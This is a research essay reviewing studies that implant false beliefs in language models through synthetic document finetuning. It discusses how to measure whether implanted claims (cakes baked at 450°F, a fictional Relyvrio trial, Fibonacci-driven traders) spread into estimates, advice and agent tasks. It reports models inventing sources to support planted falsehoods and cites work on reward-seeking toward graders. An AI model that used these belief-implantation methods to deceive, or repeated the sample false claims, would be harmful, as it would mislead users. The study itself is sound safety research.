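The cake claim offers a better question than maintenance does, because the shift it implies is large and easy to calculate. It calls for a quarter cup of vanilla extract per cake, or 12 teaspoons, where a normal recipe uses one or two. A researcher could ask how much vanilla a bakery buys in a year. If the bakery makes 100 cakes a day for 300 days, the answer is about 59 gallons at one and a half teaspoons per cake and about 469 gallons at 12. The drawback is that the amount of vanilla per cake is part of the claim itself, so the model only has to recall it and multiply.

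For questions more distant from the claim, someone has to decide how large a shift the claim implies. One option is to ask the original model about each link separately, such as how long a commercial oven lasts at 350°F and at 450°F, and use its answers to calculate the budget. Judging the trained model's estimate against that result seems fairer than judging it against a researcher's opinion about oven wear.

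Separating the trained model's answers by whether they mention the claim would also help. If only the answers that mention it shift, the claim probably works through the written reasoning, and the current judge detects most of its influence. If the other answers shift too, the claim also affects answers that the judge now discards as ambiguous.

Training might change a model's estimates for reasons unrelated to the claim, so the test needs controls. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical methods for editing a model's weights correctly updated, on average, about 63% of the related facts that should have changed along with an edited fact, but also corrupted about 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. SDF may do less damage, but researchers should still include estimates that the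 claim shouldn't affect, such as the maintenance budget of a laundry. They could also train a second model on similar documents that give 350°F, to check that training on thousands of texts about cake doesn't by itself change the model's estimates about bakeries.

Searches of research preprints up to late 2026 found no study that compares the shift in a model's Fermi estimates with the shift that an implanted claim implies, though some recent work has parts of this design. The knowledge-editing study just mentioned checks whether each related fact changed to exactly the right answer, so it can't detect a number that moves halfway. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) measures the shift from the same model before training, and its control models, trained on emotionally neutral replies, did not show that shift. But it measures how often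 the model chooses one option over others, and multiple-choice answers don't provide a numerical estimate to compare with a predicted one.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It used SDF to train copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on matched sets of documents that describe different motives for using AI assistants. In the prosocial set, most users want to help others, and in the antisocial set, most want to exploit them. The models' estimates of the percentage of users with each motive shifted in the direction of their training documents. This is close to asking about the implanted belief directly, since the documents are about users' motives.

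A second, less direct estimate came from a game in which the model has $10 and can send some of it to another player. The amount sent triples on the way, and the other player decides how much to return. With no record of the other player's past behavior, models trained on prosocial documents predicted that they would get more back from sending the full $10 than models trained on antisocial documents did. The gap appeared for users of AI assistants, people in general and AI agents, and was largest for users. Training on the documents evidently changed this estimate even though the documents never mention it.

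The result did not fully carry over to a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Its expected return was $12.60 after prosocial training and $13.20 after antisocial training, a small difference in the wrong direction, even though the prosocial version still sent more money. Kumar and colleagues also don't work out how much the expected return should fall if most users are exploitative, so readers can check whether an estimate moved in the direction the documents imply, but not whether it moved by the right amount.

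## Do implanted beliefs show up in advice and writing?

Advice is harder to assess than a Fermi estimate because it usually doesn't end in a number that we can compare with another. This makes it harder to tell whether an implanted claim changed what a model recommended or only supplied a reason for something it would have recommended anyway. Writing tasks add another complication, because a model that has just trained on thousands of texts about one subject may bring that subject up in a story or an essay where it doesn't belong.

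### Causal implications by category

Many of the causal implications questions from Slocum and colleagues are requests for advice. SDF models and models with a persuasive system prompt used the implanted claim in their answers, while models with edited weights mostly did not. The results chart again shows rates for each plausibility category without printed values, and the accompanying text covers only one category, events after the knowledge cutoff.

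As on the Fermi estimates, the original model already scored high in that category. This is more surprising here, because the judge in this test counts silence as the original claim. To score high, the original model must often have said something that fits only the false version, presumably by treating the Assad regime in Syria, for example, as still in power. (The judge may also have applied the rule loosely.)

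For the other three categories, the silence rule lowers the trained model's rate, so a rate well above the original model's means that the trained model's answers included details of the implanted claim even though the questions never mentioned it. As with Fermi estimates, I still expect lower rates for egregious claims than for subtle ones.

Sutradhar and Roger used the same kind of test on 25 SDF versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, each trained on 10,000 documents about one claim. Their after-cutoff claims are invented events, such as CERN announcing a "chrono force" in March 2026, so a model has no reason to assume them by default. Some of their questions also leave less room for silence. For the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, they ask which national capital in North America is the highest. A model has to name a city, and only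 one that uses the claim will name New York. (The question isn't perfect, since a city in the Himalayas wouldn't be in North America.)

How far such effects reach probably depends on how closely a question relates to the training material. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Political leanings learned from conversations may spread differently from a factual claim learned from documents, so this result is only a rough guide to SDF.

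### Advice on a finance curriculum

For causal implications, Slocum and colleagues publish answers about the claim that traders unconsciously favor Fibonacci ratios. The user sits on a committee redesigning a Master of Finance program. The committee has room for only a few more requirements and must choose between traditional subjects, such as derivatives pricing, and courses in cognitive psychology and neuroscience. The user asks which would prepare students best.

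The SDF model recommends psychology and neuroscience and gives five reasons. The first, that behavioral economics has found traders to be less than rational, is based on real research. The other four come from the universe context: Dr. Marconi's research, the brain-imaging studies (by a Dr. James Chen), the 23% gain at the hedge fund (Aurelius Capital) and the analysis of 14 million trades.

The answer never discusses what students would lose by taking less derivatives pricing, although the user asked about exactly that choice.

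The weight-edited model gives four arguments for psychology and neuroscience and three for the traditional courses. It then suggests a compromise in which the school adds psychology to existing courses and offers electives to students who want more. It mentions neither Fibonacci nor any of the invented research.

Here too, the published set has no answer from the original model, so we can't tell whether the implanted claim turned balanced advice into a firm recommendation. The recommendation does fit the claim, because a finance school has more reason to teach psychology if traders' minds leave a measurable pattern in prices. But the original model might also have favored psychology, since behavioral finance is an established field and the question makes that answer more likely by proposing neuroscience, an unusual subject for a finance degree. I suspect that whoever wrote the question had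 Dr. Chen's brain scans in mind.

The prompted model's answer is almost the same as the SDF model's, which makes the comparison harder still. Both give the same five reasons under the same headings in the same order, and both end with the same good wishes. Both also mistakenly call Aurelius Capital a high-frequency trading firm, merging two consecutive sentences of the universe context, one that mentions such firms and one that mentions Aurelius. Yet prompted models often give up an implanted claim when someone challenges it, and SDF models usually don't. So this kind of advice can look the same whether the belief behind it is shallow or deep.

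To find out whether the claim changes the advice itself, researchers could ask the original model and the SDF model the question a hundred times each and count how often each recommends requiring the psychology courses. The current judge can't detect a change in the advice, since it would pass an answer that cites Dr. Marconi and then recommends derivatives pricing.

All the specific evidence in the SDF model's answer comes from the universe context, so we can't tell from this answer whether the model can support the claim with evidence that wasn't in its documents. Sutradhar and Roger give an example of a model that does. They trained one model on documents about roughly a thousand false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a tag, and then gave it new claims in the same tag. In one of their published answers, the model is given a single false statement and asked for advice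 on a related matter. It presents the statement as its own knowledge, makes up an authority to support it and dismisses the true version as outdated. They note that SDF models invent support for their implanted claims in a similar way. Made-up sources make the error more convincing, so this is worse for someone taking the advice than a false statement alone.

### Relevant use and excess mention

In one downstream task, the model writes a web page with a sample baking recipe. A cake recipe needs an oven temperature whatever the model believes, so the belief only determines which number appears. A model that believes the implanted claim should write 450°F instead of 350°F.

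Suppose a novelist asks for help with a book about a pharmaceutical salesperson, and the model's suggestions include the clinical results of a real drug that the novelist never mentioned. The most likely explanation is that the model was recently trained on a lot of text about that drug.

The recipe is an example of relevant use, and the drug in the novel is an example of excess mention. Counting only how often the implanted subject appears doesn't distinguish between them. A developer who wants a model to act on a belief needs relevant use. Excess mention is a side effect that makes the model worse at ordinary work and can reveal the training to anyone looking for it.

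Fiction is particularly weak evidence of what a model believes, because the model can write a character who reads a false trial result without believing the result itself. Persuasive essays are weak evidence too, because the user has chosen the position. Recipes and medical advice are better evidence, because the reader will take their contents as true.

Even the recipe needs a control, because a model might have learned to write "450°F" for any oven temperature. Researchers could check this by also asking for a baked custard recipe, which normally needs a much cooler oven. If the model gives 450°F for the custard too, it may be repeating a number instead of applying a belief about cakes.

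Models do make this kind of mistake, which *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) calls priming. After learning a text that featured the color vermilion, a model began to give vermilion as the color of unrelated things, such as polluted water, and these answers replaced ones it had previously been very sure of. An earlier workshop paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, found that claims that conflict with common knowledge cause more priming than mundane claims or scrambled text. If SDF behaves similarly, the claims that models find hardest to believe could also turn up most often where they don't belong.

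### The Relyvrio tests

Slocum and colleagues measure excess mention directly. Their example is Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the real drug amid controversy, and it was later withdrawn. In the implanted version, an FDA advisory committee voted 12–0 to recommend it in November 2022, after a trial in which the drug slowed patients' functional decline by 37% and extended survival by 6.2 months.

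They put three kinds of request to the model, none of which asks about Relyvrio.

| Request | Example | What a mention looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | How does the FDA usually evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases? | Relyvrio appears as a recent example, with the 37% figure |
| Distantly related | What should someone consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy? | The answer says treatments like Relyvrio need nuanced policy |
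| Unrelated, with trigger words | How can a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson make committee votes moving? | A character whose sister died of ALS reviews the Relyvrio results |

The trigger words are there to provoke a mention of Relyvrio. The novel has nothing to do with ALS, but "pharmaceutical", "committee" and "voting" all fit the training documents, so a model that brings up Relyvrio too readily will probably do so here.

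A response counts as a mention if it brings up the drug or the committee's vote, even if it describes the real controversy instead of a unanimous vote. The score therefore measures how often the subject comes up, not what the model believes about it. It should be compared with the original model's score, especially on the closely related requests, where any model might reasonably choose Relyvrio as an example.

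Slocum and colleagues ran these tests for egregious claims, subtle claims and events before the cutoff. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned the subject much more often than the original model did, including where it plainly didn't belong. The researchers don't report the rates here either, so we know how the models rank but not how much they differ.

The subject also shows up in the model's activations. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, Slocum and colleagues ran 2,000 ordinary web texts through the model before and after training it on synthetic documents, and averaged the difference in its activations. Although the texts had nothing to do with the implanted claim, the difference encoded the claim's subject. When the researchers added more of this difference to the trained model's activations, it wrote text that resembled its training documents.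 The training had evidently biased the model toward the subject regardless of what it was reading.

### How web pages and a masked tag reduce mentions

Both standard remedies for salience, the ordinary web pages and the masked tag, reduce mentions, especially on the more distant requests. Adding the tag reduces them more than the web pages alone.

When every training text is about Relyvrio, the model can improve its predictions by expecting Relyvrio at the start of any text. Adding an equal number of web pages makes that guess wrong half the time. The tag then lets the model tell the two kinds of text apart.

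This also explains why the web pages are needed alongside the tag. If every training text carries the tag, the model has no untagged texts to contrast with them, and Slocum and colleagues found that removing the web pages increased salience again. When they left the tag unmasked, so that the model was trained to produce it as well as read it, the model believed the claim less. Causal implications was one of the two tests on which scores fell most. They don't explain why.

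They tried several alternatives:

- **Hiding more of each document.** They masked a summary placed before the document, its first third, or an invented user request that the document could answer. Some of these versions weakened the belief.
- **Training on conversations.** Synthetic chats about the claim, mixed with ordinary chats, worked well too.
- **Using fewer documents.** Going from 40,000 to 8,000 strongly reduced mentions, but it also reduced belief.
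- **Penalizing change.** They penalized a small model for departing from its original predictions on the web pages. This helped only when the penalty was very large, and it worked less well than the tag.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which uses the Relyvrio claim among others, found that using fewer documents or more unrelated text also weakened the bias in the model's activations.

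This problem is worse for Sutradhar and Roger, because their model always has a claim in its prompt and could bring it into every answer. To teach the model to leave out irrelevant claims, they include training examples that pair a claim with an unrelated request. The target response in these examples is the one the original model gave without any claim in its prompt.

Reducing mentions doesn't undo SDF's other effects on a model. Sutradhar and Roger asked their one-claim SDF models whether things were real and found that the models had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. That could affect factual writing about any subject, not just the implanted one.

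### Is frequent mention evidence of belief?

A model that brings up Relyvrio in every other answer doesn't necessarily hold a strong belief about it, because a model that merely overuses the subject would behave in much the same way. Mentions are evidence of belief only if belief makes them more likely than overuse does. Suppose a model that believes the claim mentions Relyvrio in 60% of its answers to distantly related requests, and a model that merely overuses the subject does so in 50%. If we start out thinking the two are equally likely, one mention raises the probability of belief from 50% to only about 55% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5)).

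The best evidence that mentions don't depend on belief comes from another test by Slocum and colleagues. They told models that someone had recently trained them on false information and asked what it might be, then repeated the question with "true" in place of "false". The models mentioned the subject of the implanted claim about equally often in both cases, whereas a model that believed the claim should bring it up mainly when asked about true information. In one answer, the model suggests that it might have learned something false about "emerging medical research" and offers Relyvrio as an example, without saying whether the drug works.

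The wording of the synthetic documents can also lead a model to mention an implanted claim. The documents use words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web text does, and a model asked whether it has any surprising beliefs often states the implanted claim. A request for surprising facts for a magazine article might well produce the same result, which would reflect the style of the documents more than the strength of the belief.

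This casts some doubt on the causal implications results, because a model that mentions the subject of its implanted belief everywhere will score well even if it isn't reasoning about consequences.

Slocum and colleagues can reply that their final procedure greatly reduces salience while largely preserving belief. They compared versions of the training on six measures of belief, one of which was causal implications. If the causal scores came only from overuse, they should have fallen along with the mentions, but they mostly didn't. I find this fairly convincing evidence that overuse doesn't explain everything. It is less conclusive about how much overuse contributes, because in the other five measures the model is asked about the claim or shown it, and because the final models still mention the subject more than they should.

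Reducing salience can also go too far. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, found that their models could recall the implanted information when asked about it directly, but it didn't come up in later evaluations and had no effect on the models' reasoning or actions there. Among other changes, they dropped the tag to make the information more salient. This may be the right choice for someone who needs a model to use what it has learned, but it makes success harder to interpret, because it encourages the model to mention the information too much as well as to use it when relevant.

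One way to separate relevant use from excess mention would be to train a second model on the same number of documents about the true history of Relyvrio. Both models should bring up the drug about equally often, and any difference in their advice would have to come from what the documents say about it. Slocum and colleagues have implanted true claims alongside false ones, though only to study how a model represents them internally. No published test yet seems to score relevant use and excess mention separately on the same SDF models for ordinary writing assignments, such as stories, essays and articles.

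## Do implanted beliefs guide agent tasks?

A program that runs an oven has to contain a temperature, whereas a novel can simply leave out Relyvrio. The model needs the information in question to do a task like the oven program well, so a trained model can hardly finish without relying on either the implanted claim or the true one.

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps. It calls tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and reads what they return before deciding what to do next. Slocum and colleagues describe their downstream tasks as "agentic", and the requests include lists of tools. But the tools don't return anything, which limits what we can learn about agents from the results.

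### Results on the downstream tasks

SDF models often used the implanted claim on these tasks, except when the claim was egregious. Models with a persuasive system prompt also used it often, but weight-edited models did not.

Slocum and colleagues point out that the SDF result is the more surprising one because the tasks look nothing like the training data. The model has to recall information from articles and textbook passages while planning software.

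The cake claim belongs to the weaker, egregious group, so the smart oven may not be a typical success. But that group is too mixed for its average to be much of a guide to any one claim.

### The trading algorithm, step by step

For downstream tasks, the published responses are again about traders and Fibonacci ratios. The task is to debug and improve a high-frequency trading algorithm that can find important price levels but can't predict whether a price will bounce off a level or break through it. The model has five tools, which provide market data, test strategies on past prices, model traders' behavior, monitor performance and search a database of academic research. The algorithm must trade in under a millisecond, limit losses and work across several types of asset.

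The request also contains the hint about retracement levels, which will make anyone who knows chart analysis think of Fibonacci.

The SDF model first plans to collect market data, look for orders clustered around Fibonacci levels and build a model of Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring, the invented effect from the universe context. It cites Dr. Marconi's 2018 research as the basis for this. Then it writes Python code that encodes the claim as a list called `retracement_levels`, which contains 0.236, 0.382 and 0.618. The next line adds three "neural activation coefficients" of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The universe context mentions brain scans but gives no such coefficients, so the model has made them up to turn the story into something a program can use.

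| | SDF model | Prompted model | Weight-edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the invented effect and research | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price levels | 23.6%, 38.2%, 61.8% | 23.6%, 38.2%, 61.8% | 23.6%, 38.2%, 50%, 61.8%, 78.6% |
| Offered tools it plans to use | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | None |
| What it does if the levels predict poorly | Nothing specified | Tries three other levels | Nothing specified |

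The weight-edited model also uses Fibonacci levels, so their presence alone is weak evidence of an implanted belief. A model that thinks Fibonacci trading is superstition might still include them because many traders watch them. The choice of levels is slightly stronger evidence, since the SDF model lists exactly the three in the universe context, while the weight-edited model adds 50% and 78.6%, which are also common in chart analysis. The clearest evidence is still the invented effect and its invented discoverer.

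The weight-edited response is also a poor comparison because it does not match the request. It describes a system that sends alerts to traders, names five tools that the request did not provide, and allows 200 milliseconds to process each price when the request requires less than one. Either the editing damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, or someone paired the response with the wrong request. Here too, a response from the original model would have been more useful.

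### Using the claim and doing the job

The downstream judge assesses which version of the facts a response relies on, not the quality of the work. The SDF model's trading code has an elementary flaw, because it trains on prices from 2020 to 2023 and then tests on prices from 2022. This overlap would make almost any strategy look better than it is. The code also covers only three stocks, all American technology companies, although the trading desk asked for several types of asset.

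A model response from Sutradhar and Roger contains a worse mistake. They gave a small model the false claim that the boundary between the Earth's crust and mantle sinks by 2–3 km where one plate slides under another. They then asked it for a technical report, for use in planning infrastructure, on how the depth of the boundary would change under the Pacific Northwest over the next century. The model gave a rate of 1.2 km per thousand years, which is 120 meters per century, but concluded that the boundary would sink by 1.2 km in the next hundred years. The judge counted the response as belief, correctly under its rules, because the model treated the false effect as real. A high implanted belief rate therefore doesn't show that the model can reason well with what it believes.

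Some of their other tasks are almost direct questions about the implanted claim. One is to write a trivia question about which film stock gave *The Godfather* its sepia tone, and the implanted claim is that a particular Kodak stock did.

### A plan in a single response

The trading test ends after one response, so it doesn't show whether the code works. The SDF model's code imports the tools as if they were Python libraries and calls a function, `train_fba_model`, which was not in the request. In a working environment, this call would probably fail. The model would then have to read the error and decide whether to look for another function, write its own or drop the idea. We would learn more about the belief from that decision than from the plan.

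The backtest would be even more revealing, because if traders are not really drawn to Fibonacci levels, a fair test should find that these levels predict prices no better than others. The SDF model's code only records the results of the backtest. If accuracy is below 70%, the prompted model's code replaces the levels with 21.4%, 34.6% and 55.8%, none of which is standard, and tries again. This difference is weak evidence, since it comes from one response per model. A single response also doesn't show whether a belief would survive the results of acting on it, as it must if it is to guide an agent.

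Long tasks also give the model more chances to be inconsistent. Suppose a model uses 450°F in 95% of its decisions about baking temperature and 350°F in the rest, and a smart-oven project contains 20 such decisions across the code, tests, user manual and other files. If the decisions were independent, the model would use 450°F in all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). They probably aren't independent, because an agent rereads its earlier work and will often copy the number it finds there. Copying would make the model act on the implanted belief more often if the first file contains 450°F, and less often if it contains 350°F. A test with one response per task can't measure either effect.

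### When a search contradicts the claim

Slocum and colleagues came closer to an agent's working conditions by simulating a web search. They told the model that it was an agent, asked it an open-ended question about the implanted claim and wrote the start of its response. In the part they wrote, the model called a tool named `web_search`, which returned a detailed description of the world in which the original claim is true. The model then had to finish the response.

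Finding a document substantially reduced the SDF models' belief in the implanted claim. The same models had mostly held their position when a second model argued against them over several turns.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They gave the original model, which had no false training, a search result that supported the false claim. For most types of claim, the false result swayed the original model about as much as the true result swayed the SDF model. Models apparently give more weight to a detailed search result than to their own memory, whether the memory comes from ordinary training or from synthetic documents. The SDF model's response to the true result therefore doesn't show that its implanted beliefs were shallow.

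A model's confidence can also drop sharply after a search even if its belief was strong, because good evidence should change its mind. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the right temperature is 450°F, then finds a search result that it considers 50 times more likely if the right temperature is 350°F than if it is 450°F. Its odds in favor of 450°F should fall from 19:1 to 19:50, a probability of about 28%.

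The source of the evidence also matters. Slocum and colleagues presented the same description in several ways, all of which changed the models' answers considerably. The description had the least effect in the system prompt. It had more when a user presented it, especially one who sounded confident and authoritative, and the most when a web search returned it in an agent setting. This is a problem for anyone who wants an implanted belief to last, because agents get most of their information from tools. The researchers conclude that developers who deploy such models would need to keep them away from detailed evidence against the claim.

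The experiment makes it hard to say how often this would happen in practice. The model is asked about the claim itself, so indirect use is not measured, and it never decides to search. An agent that firmly believes cakes bake at 450°F has no reason to look it up while writing code for an oven, and might finish the job without seeing any contrary evidence. But it could also find that evidence by accident, for instance in a file of sample recipes. Recipes that give 350°F are less thorough than a full description of the true account, but there might be dozens of them, and nobody has tested which would have more influence.

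Other researchers study the same kind of conflict without implanting anything. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists several reasons a tool and a model's stored knowledge can disagree, including tools that return outdated or wrong data and models that call a tool incorrectly. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark for such conflicts, first records what a model answers from memory, then shows it a wrong result from a tool that it cannot call again. With an SDF model the situation is reversed, because the tool is right and the model's memory is wrong, but the model has no obvious way to detect this. One of the benchmark's instructions is to trust its own knowledge if it is confident and the tool disagrees. This advice is sensible, but it would lead an SDF model to keep the false claim.

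### When a wrong answer would do harm

The harm test by Slocum and colleagues also matters for agents. Even when a false answer would cause real harm, SDF models gave it much more often than a model told to pretend, at least for subtle claims and for events before the knowledge cutoff.

To see why this fits belief, suppose an agent is helping a clinic choose a treatment for ALS. A model that is only pretending that Relyvrio slows the disease by 37% should stop pretending when a patient might depend on that claim, whereas a model that believes the figure would recommend the drug as a way to help, without any conflict.

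Slocum and colleagues do not report the same gap for the other two categories. This is unsurprising for events after the cutoff, because the original model can often stop pretending and still give the same answer. The SDF models believed the egregious claims less strongly to begin with, which leaves less room for a difference.

The experiment is better evidence about pretence than about agents, because the model only reads a scenario involving harm and answers a question. An agent about to do something that could hurt a person might check its facts first. If it had a working search tool, it would probably find the true account, and the previous experiment suggests that it would then often abandon the implanted belief. So even if a model keeps an implanted belief when answering a high-stakes question, it might not act on that belief as an agent that can look things up and is careful enough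 to do so.

### Many steps and working tools

The 2026 study closest to real agent work is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) implanted claims about which coding style different parties prefer. In one version, one copy of a model learns that the automated grader scoring its code prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming work that never mentions these preferences, including ten agentic coding tasks, and counted how often each style appeared.

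This method avoids a weakness of the tests by Slocum and colleagues because it scores the work itself. The score depends on whether a program contains list comprehensions, so a model gets no credit for merely mentioning what the grader likes. Comparing two copies with opposite beliefs also removes any general effect of training on thousands of texts about coding style.

The early results were discouraging because the models could state the implanted preference but often didn't use it in a task. Even after Højmark and colleagues left out both the masked tag and the ordinary web pages, recall remained low in some environments.

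This looks inconsistent with the high downstream rates that Slocum and colleagues report. The studies used different models and different amounts of training text, which could explain part of the difference. The requests probably matter too. The trading task comes close to naming Fibonacci levels, and a request for oven code is obviously about baking. An ordinary programming task contains nothing to prompt recall of a grader's preference for double quotation marks. Højmark and Scheurer's *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* supports this explanation. In some of their experiments, writing documents closer to the test greatly improved recall. A model reworking a TypeScript program might not recall a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming, so they suggest documents about what the regulators require in that situation. Such documents help the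 model use the claim, but they also make that use less indirect.

A preference might also fail to affect the code because the model may believe the claim but have no reason to act on it. Højmark and colleagues addressed this by training three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. After SDF, each version tended to write short Python programs in the style it had learned its party prefers. Switching between two opposite sets of documents changed the share of programs with list comprehensions by as much as 97 percentage points. So an implanted claim can have a very large effect on work that never mentions it, provided the model has a reason to act on it, although these tasks were short.

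SDF can also make a model worse at long projects for reasons unrelated to belief. Højmark and Scheurer found that after SDF, gpt-oss-120b failed to end between 2% and 10% of its responses and trailed off into random text. In a test with one response, researchers can discard these cases, as Højmark and colleagues did. If the failures are independent, an agent task with 30 responses has a 45% to 96% chance of at least one. Another researcher, replying to their post, reports avoiding the loss of ability by doing SDF before training the model as an assistant. That model, Nemotron 3 120B, still acted on the implanted knowledge.

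Two other studies used implanted claims in agents, but for different questions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reproduced a setup that follows SDF with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so its results mix the effects of the documents and the further training. Sutradhar and Roger put claims about the model's situation in its prompt during agent scenarios. The special tag they had trained the model to believe did not clearly work better than ordinary system prompt text.

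No study published by late 2026 seems to have implanted an ordinary factual claim, given the model a long task with working tools, and checked which version of the facts the finished work relies on. One difficulty is that working tools return information about the real world, where the claim is false. This can be a problem even for a claim chosen for its usefulness in safety tests. In Slocum and colleagues' version of the claim that certain comments make reviewers skip code, 40% of production code contains such comments. An agent with access to a large body of code could search for them and find none. More capable models may be better at noticing such problems, and *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as an open question whether they could find inconsistencies between synthetic facts and what they learned in pretraining.

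Researchers could separate lasting use from resistance to evidence by running the same job in several environments. For the smart oven, one environment would contain nothing about baking temperatures, so the model would have to rely on memory. In another, a project file would list recipes at 350°F. In a third, a simulated oven would report burnt cakes whenever the program uses 450°F, and the model could respond by lowering the temperature, shortening the baking time or treating the simulator as broken. The original model should do the same job with the evidence reversed, with recipes at 450°F and a simulator that reports raw cakes at 350°F. We need this comparison because we can't tell whether a model abandons an implanted belief too easily without knowing how easily it abandons an ordinary one.

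## How often do models fall back on their original knowledge?

A model taught to bake cakes at 450°F was also trained on many recipes that give 350°F. If it sets the temperature to 350°F when programming a smart oven, it has fallen back on the original claim. Slocum and colleagues don't report a separate fallback rate, so we have to infer it from the implanted belief rate. That inference works for some tests and claims but hardly at all for others.

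### Fallback and silence

A fallback is a response that relies on the original claim. Bakery safety rules that mention only gloves and dry floors rely on neither the original claim nor the implanted one, so they count as silence. A fallback means that the model used the original claim when the task required one of the two, while silence may only mean that the task required neither.

The published rates for downstream tasks and Fermi estimates leave out ambiguous responses, so one minus the rate gives fallback as a share of the classified responses only. In the earlier invented example of 40 responses about bakeries, 12 use the implanted claim, 3 use the original and 25 use neither. Fallback is 20% of the classified responses (3 of 15) but 7.5% of all responses (3 of 40). If the model assumed 350°F in the other 25 without saying so, the true rate of fallback would be 70% (28 of 40).

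For causal implications, the judge counts most responses that show neither belief toward the original claim. One minus the implanted-belief rate therefore includes these responses as well as those that fall back on original knowledge, so it could be high even for a model that never relied on 350°F.

Partial fallback is even harder to detect. A model might set the oven to 400°F, a temperature between the implanted claim and the original one. The downstream judge treats confused or inaccurate details as ambiguous, so the rate would probably exclude this response, even though the original claim seems to have affected it.

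Some claims add something to the world instead of replacing a number. One of the egregious claims is that New Zealand has a third main island, Middle Island, with 650,000 residents and a capital called Meridian. If a trained model plans a trip through only the North and South Islands, it may have fallen back on its original knowledge, or it may have left out Middle Island to save time. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need a task that requires a complete list of the islands, such as writing an order form on which customers choose their island.

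### Where fallback concentrates

Models fall back on their original knowledge most often for egregious claims, the only category where Slocum and colleagues don't report high implanted belief rates on downstream tasks. The case for a similar pattern in causal implications and Fermi estimates depends on other tests.

Those tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers showed trained models a description of each world and asked which was more likely, the models did not strongly favor the implanted one if its claim was egregious. When asked to find the error in a text that assumed the implanted claim, the models mostly succeeded only with the least plausible claims.

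The fully trained model scored about 80% on direct questions about one egregious claim, that programmers use "ignore below" comments to make reviewers skip code. So roughly a fifth of the classified answers fit the model's original knowledge, even though the questions were direct. Indirect requests might produce more fallback, since they contain fewer reminders of the training documents, but no published figure shows whether they do for this claim.

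The pattern is probably partly due to the original model knowing more that is relevant to some claims than to others. The temperature for baking a cake appears in many recipes, and the inverse square law appears throughout physics. The chemistry that seals cracks in Roman concrete comes up far less often, so a model has less related knowledge to lead it back to the true account.

### Events after the knowledge cutoff

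For events after the cutoff, a high score doesn't show that the model avoided falling back, because the original model often already assigns a high probability to the implanted version. For example, a trained model that relied entirely on its original knowledge would still usually treat the Assad regime as being in power.

The judge compares responses with the true event, but the original model never learned about that event. A response that describes it correctly therefore can't be a fallback to the model's original knowledge.

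The original model refused 50% of direct questions and the trained model refused 20%, so leaving out refusals also hides some of the training's effect. If both models gave the implanted version for 90% of the questions they answered, their published rates would be identical, but the implanted version would appear in 72% of all the trained model's responses (0.8 × 0.9) and 45% of the original model's (0.5 × 0.9).

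The list of claims in this category also has a problem. Three of its five entries describe things that largely did happen:

| Entry in the list | What happened |
|---|---|
| Attackers killed or injured Minnesota lawmakers, including Melissa Hortman and John Hoffman, on June 14, 2025 | A gunman killed Hortman and wounded Hoffman on that date |
| Police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on March 15, 2025 | Police detained İmamoğlu on March 19 |
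| Physicists at Aalto University announced a quantum theory of gravity in May 2025 | They did announce one, though whether it is a major breakthrough is open to dispute |

This conflicts with the explanation from Slocum and colleagues, who say that the surprising events never occurred in the implanted versions. The list may give the true version of these three claims by mistake. The high baseline supports this reading. If the researchers had really implanted the three events, the original model would have had to guess some of them to average above 40% across the five claims, even with perfect scores on the other two. But hints in the questions could have helped it guess, so the baseline doesn't prove that the list is wrong.

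If the list is correct as printed, the training taught the model some real news, so a high score on those entries would not show that the model believes something false. Either way, this category is a poor test of whether models fall back on their original knowledge.

### What predicts success

Slocum and colleagues predicted how well the training would work for each claim using the two measures of plausibility mentioned earlier: the original model's rating from 1 to 10, and the logarithm of the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions.

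They then fitted an S-shaped curve to see how closely each measure predicted the trained model's scores on five tests. These are the values Slocum and colleagues report, where 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Test of the trained model | Probability of the false option | Plausibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answer open-ended questions about the claim | 0.634 | 0.178 |
| Choose between the true and false options | 0.388 | 0.137 |
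| Decide which of two described worlds is more likely | 0.572 | 0.575 |
| Answer after a warning about false training | 0.643 | 0.201 |
| Find the falsehood in a text | 0.625 | 0.732 |

The probability does fairly well on four of the five tests. The rating does badly on three, but it matches the probability on the comparison of worlds and beats it on finding falsehoods. In those two tests, the trained model evaluates an account of the claim, which is close to what the original model does when it gives the rating. A model's stated opinion of a claim may therefore predict its later judgments of the claim reasonably well, but its answers to questions poorly.

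Part of the probability's advantage may come from its logarithmic scale. A model might assign the false option a probability of one in a thousand for one claim and one in a billion for another. Both claims would probably get a 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the natural logarithms of the two probabilities are about −7 and −21.

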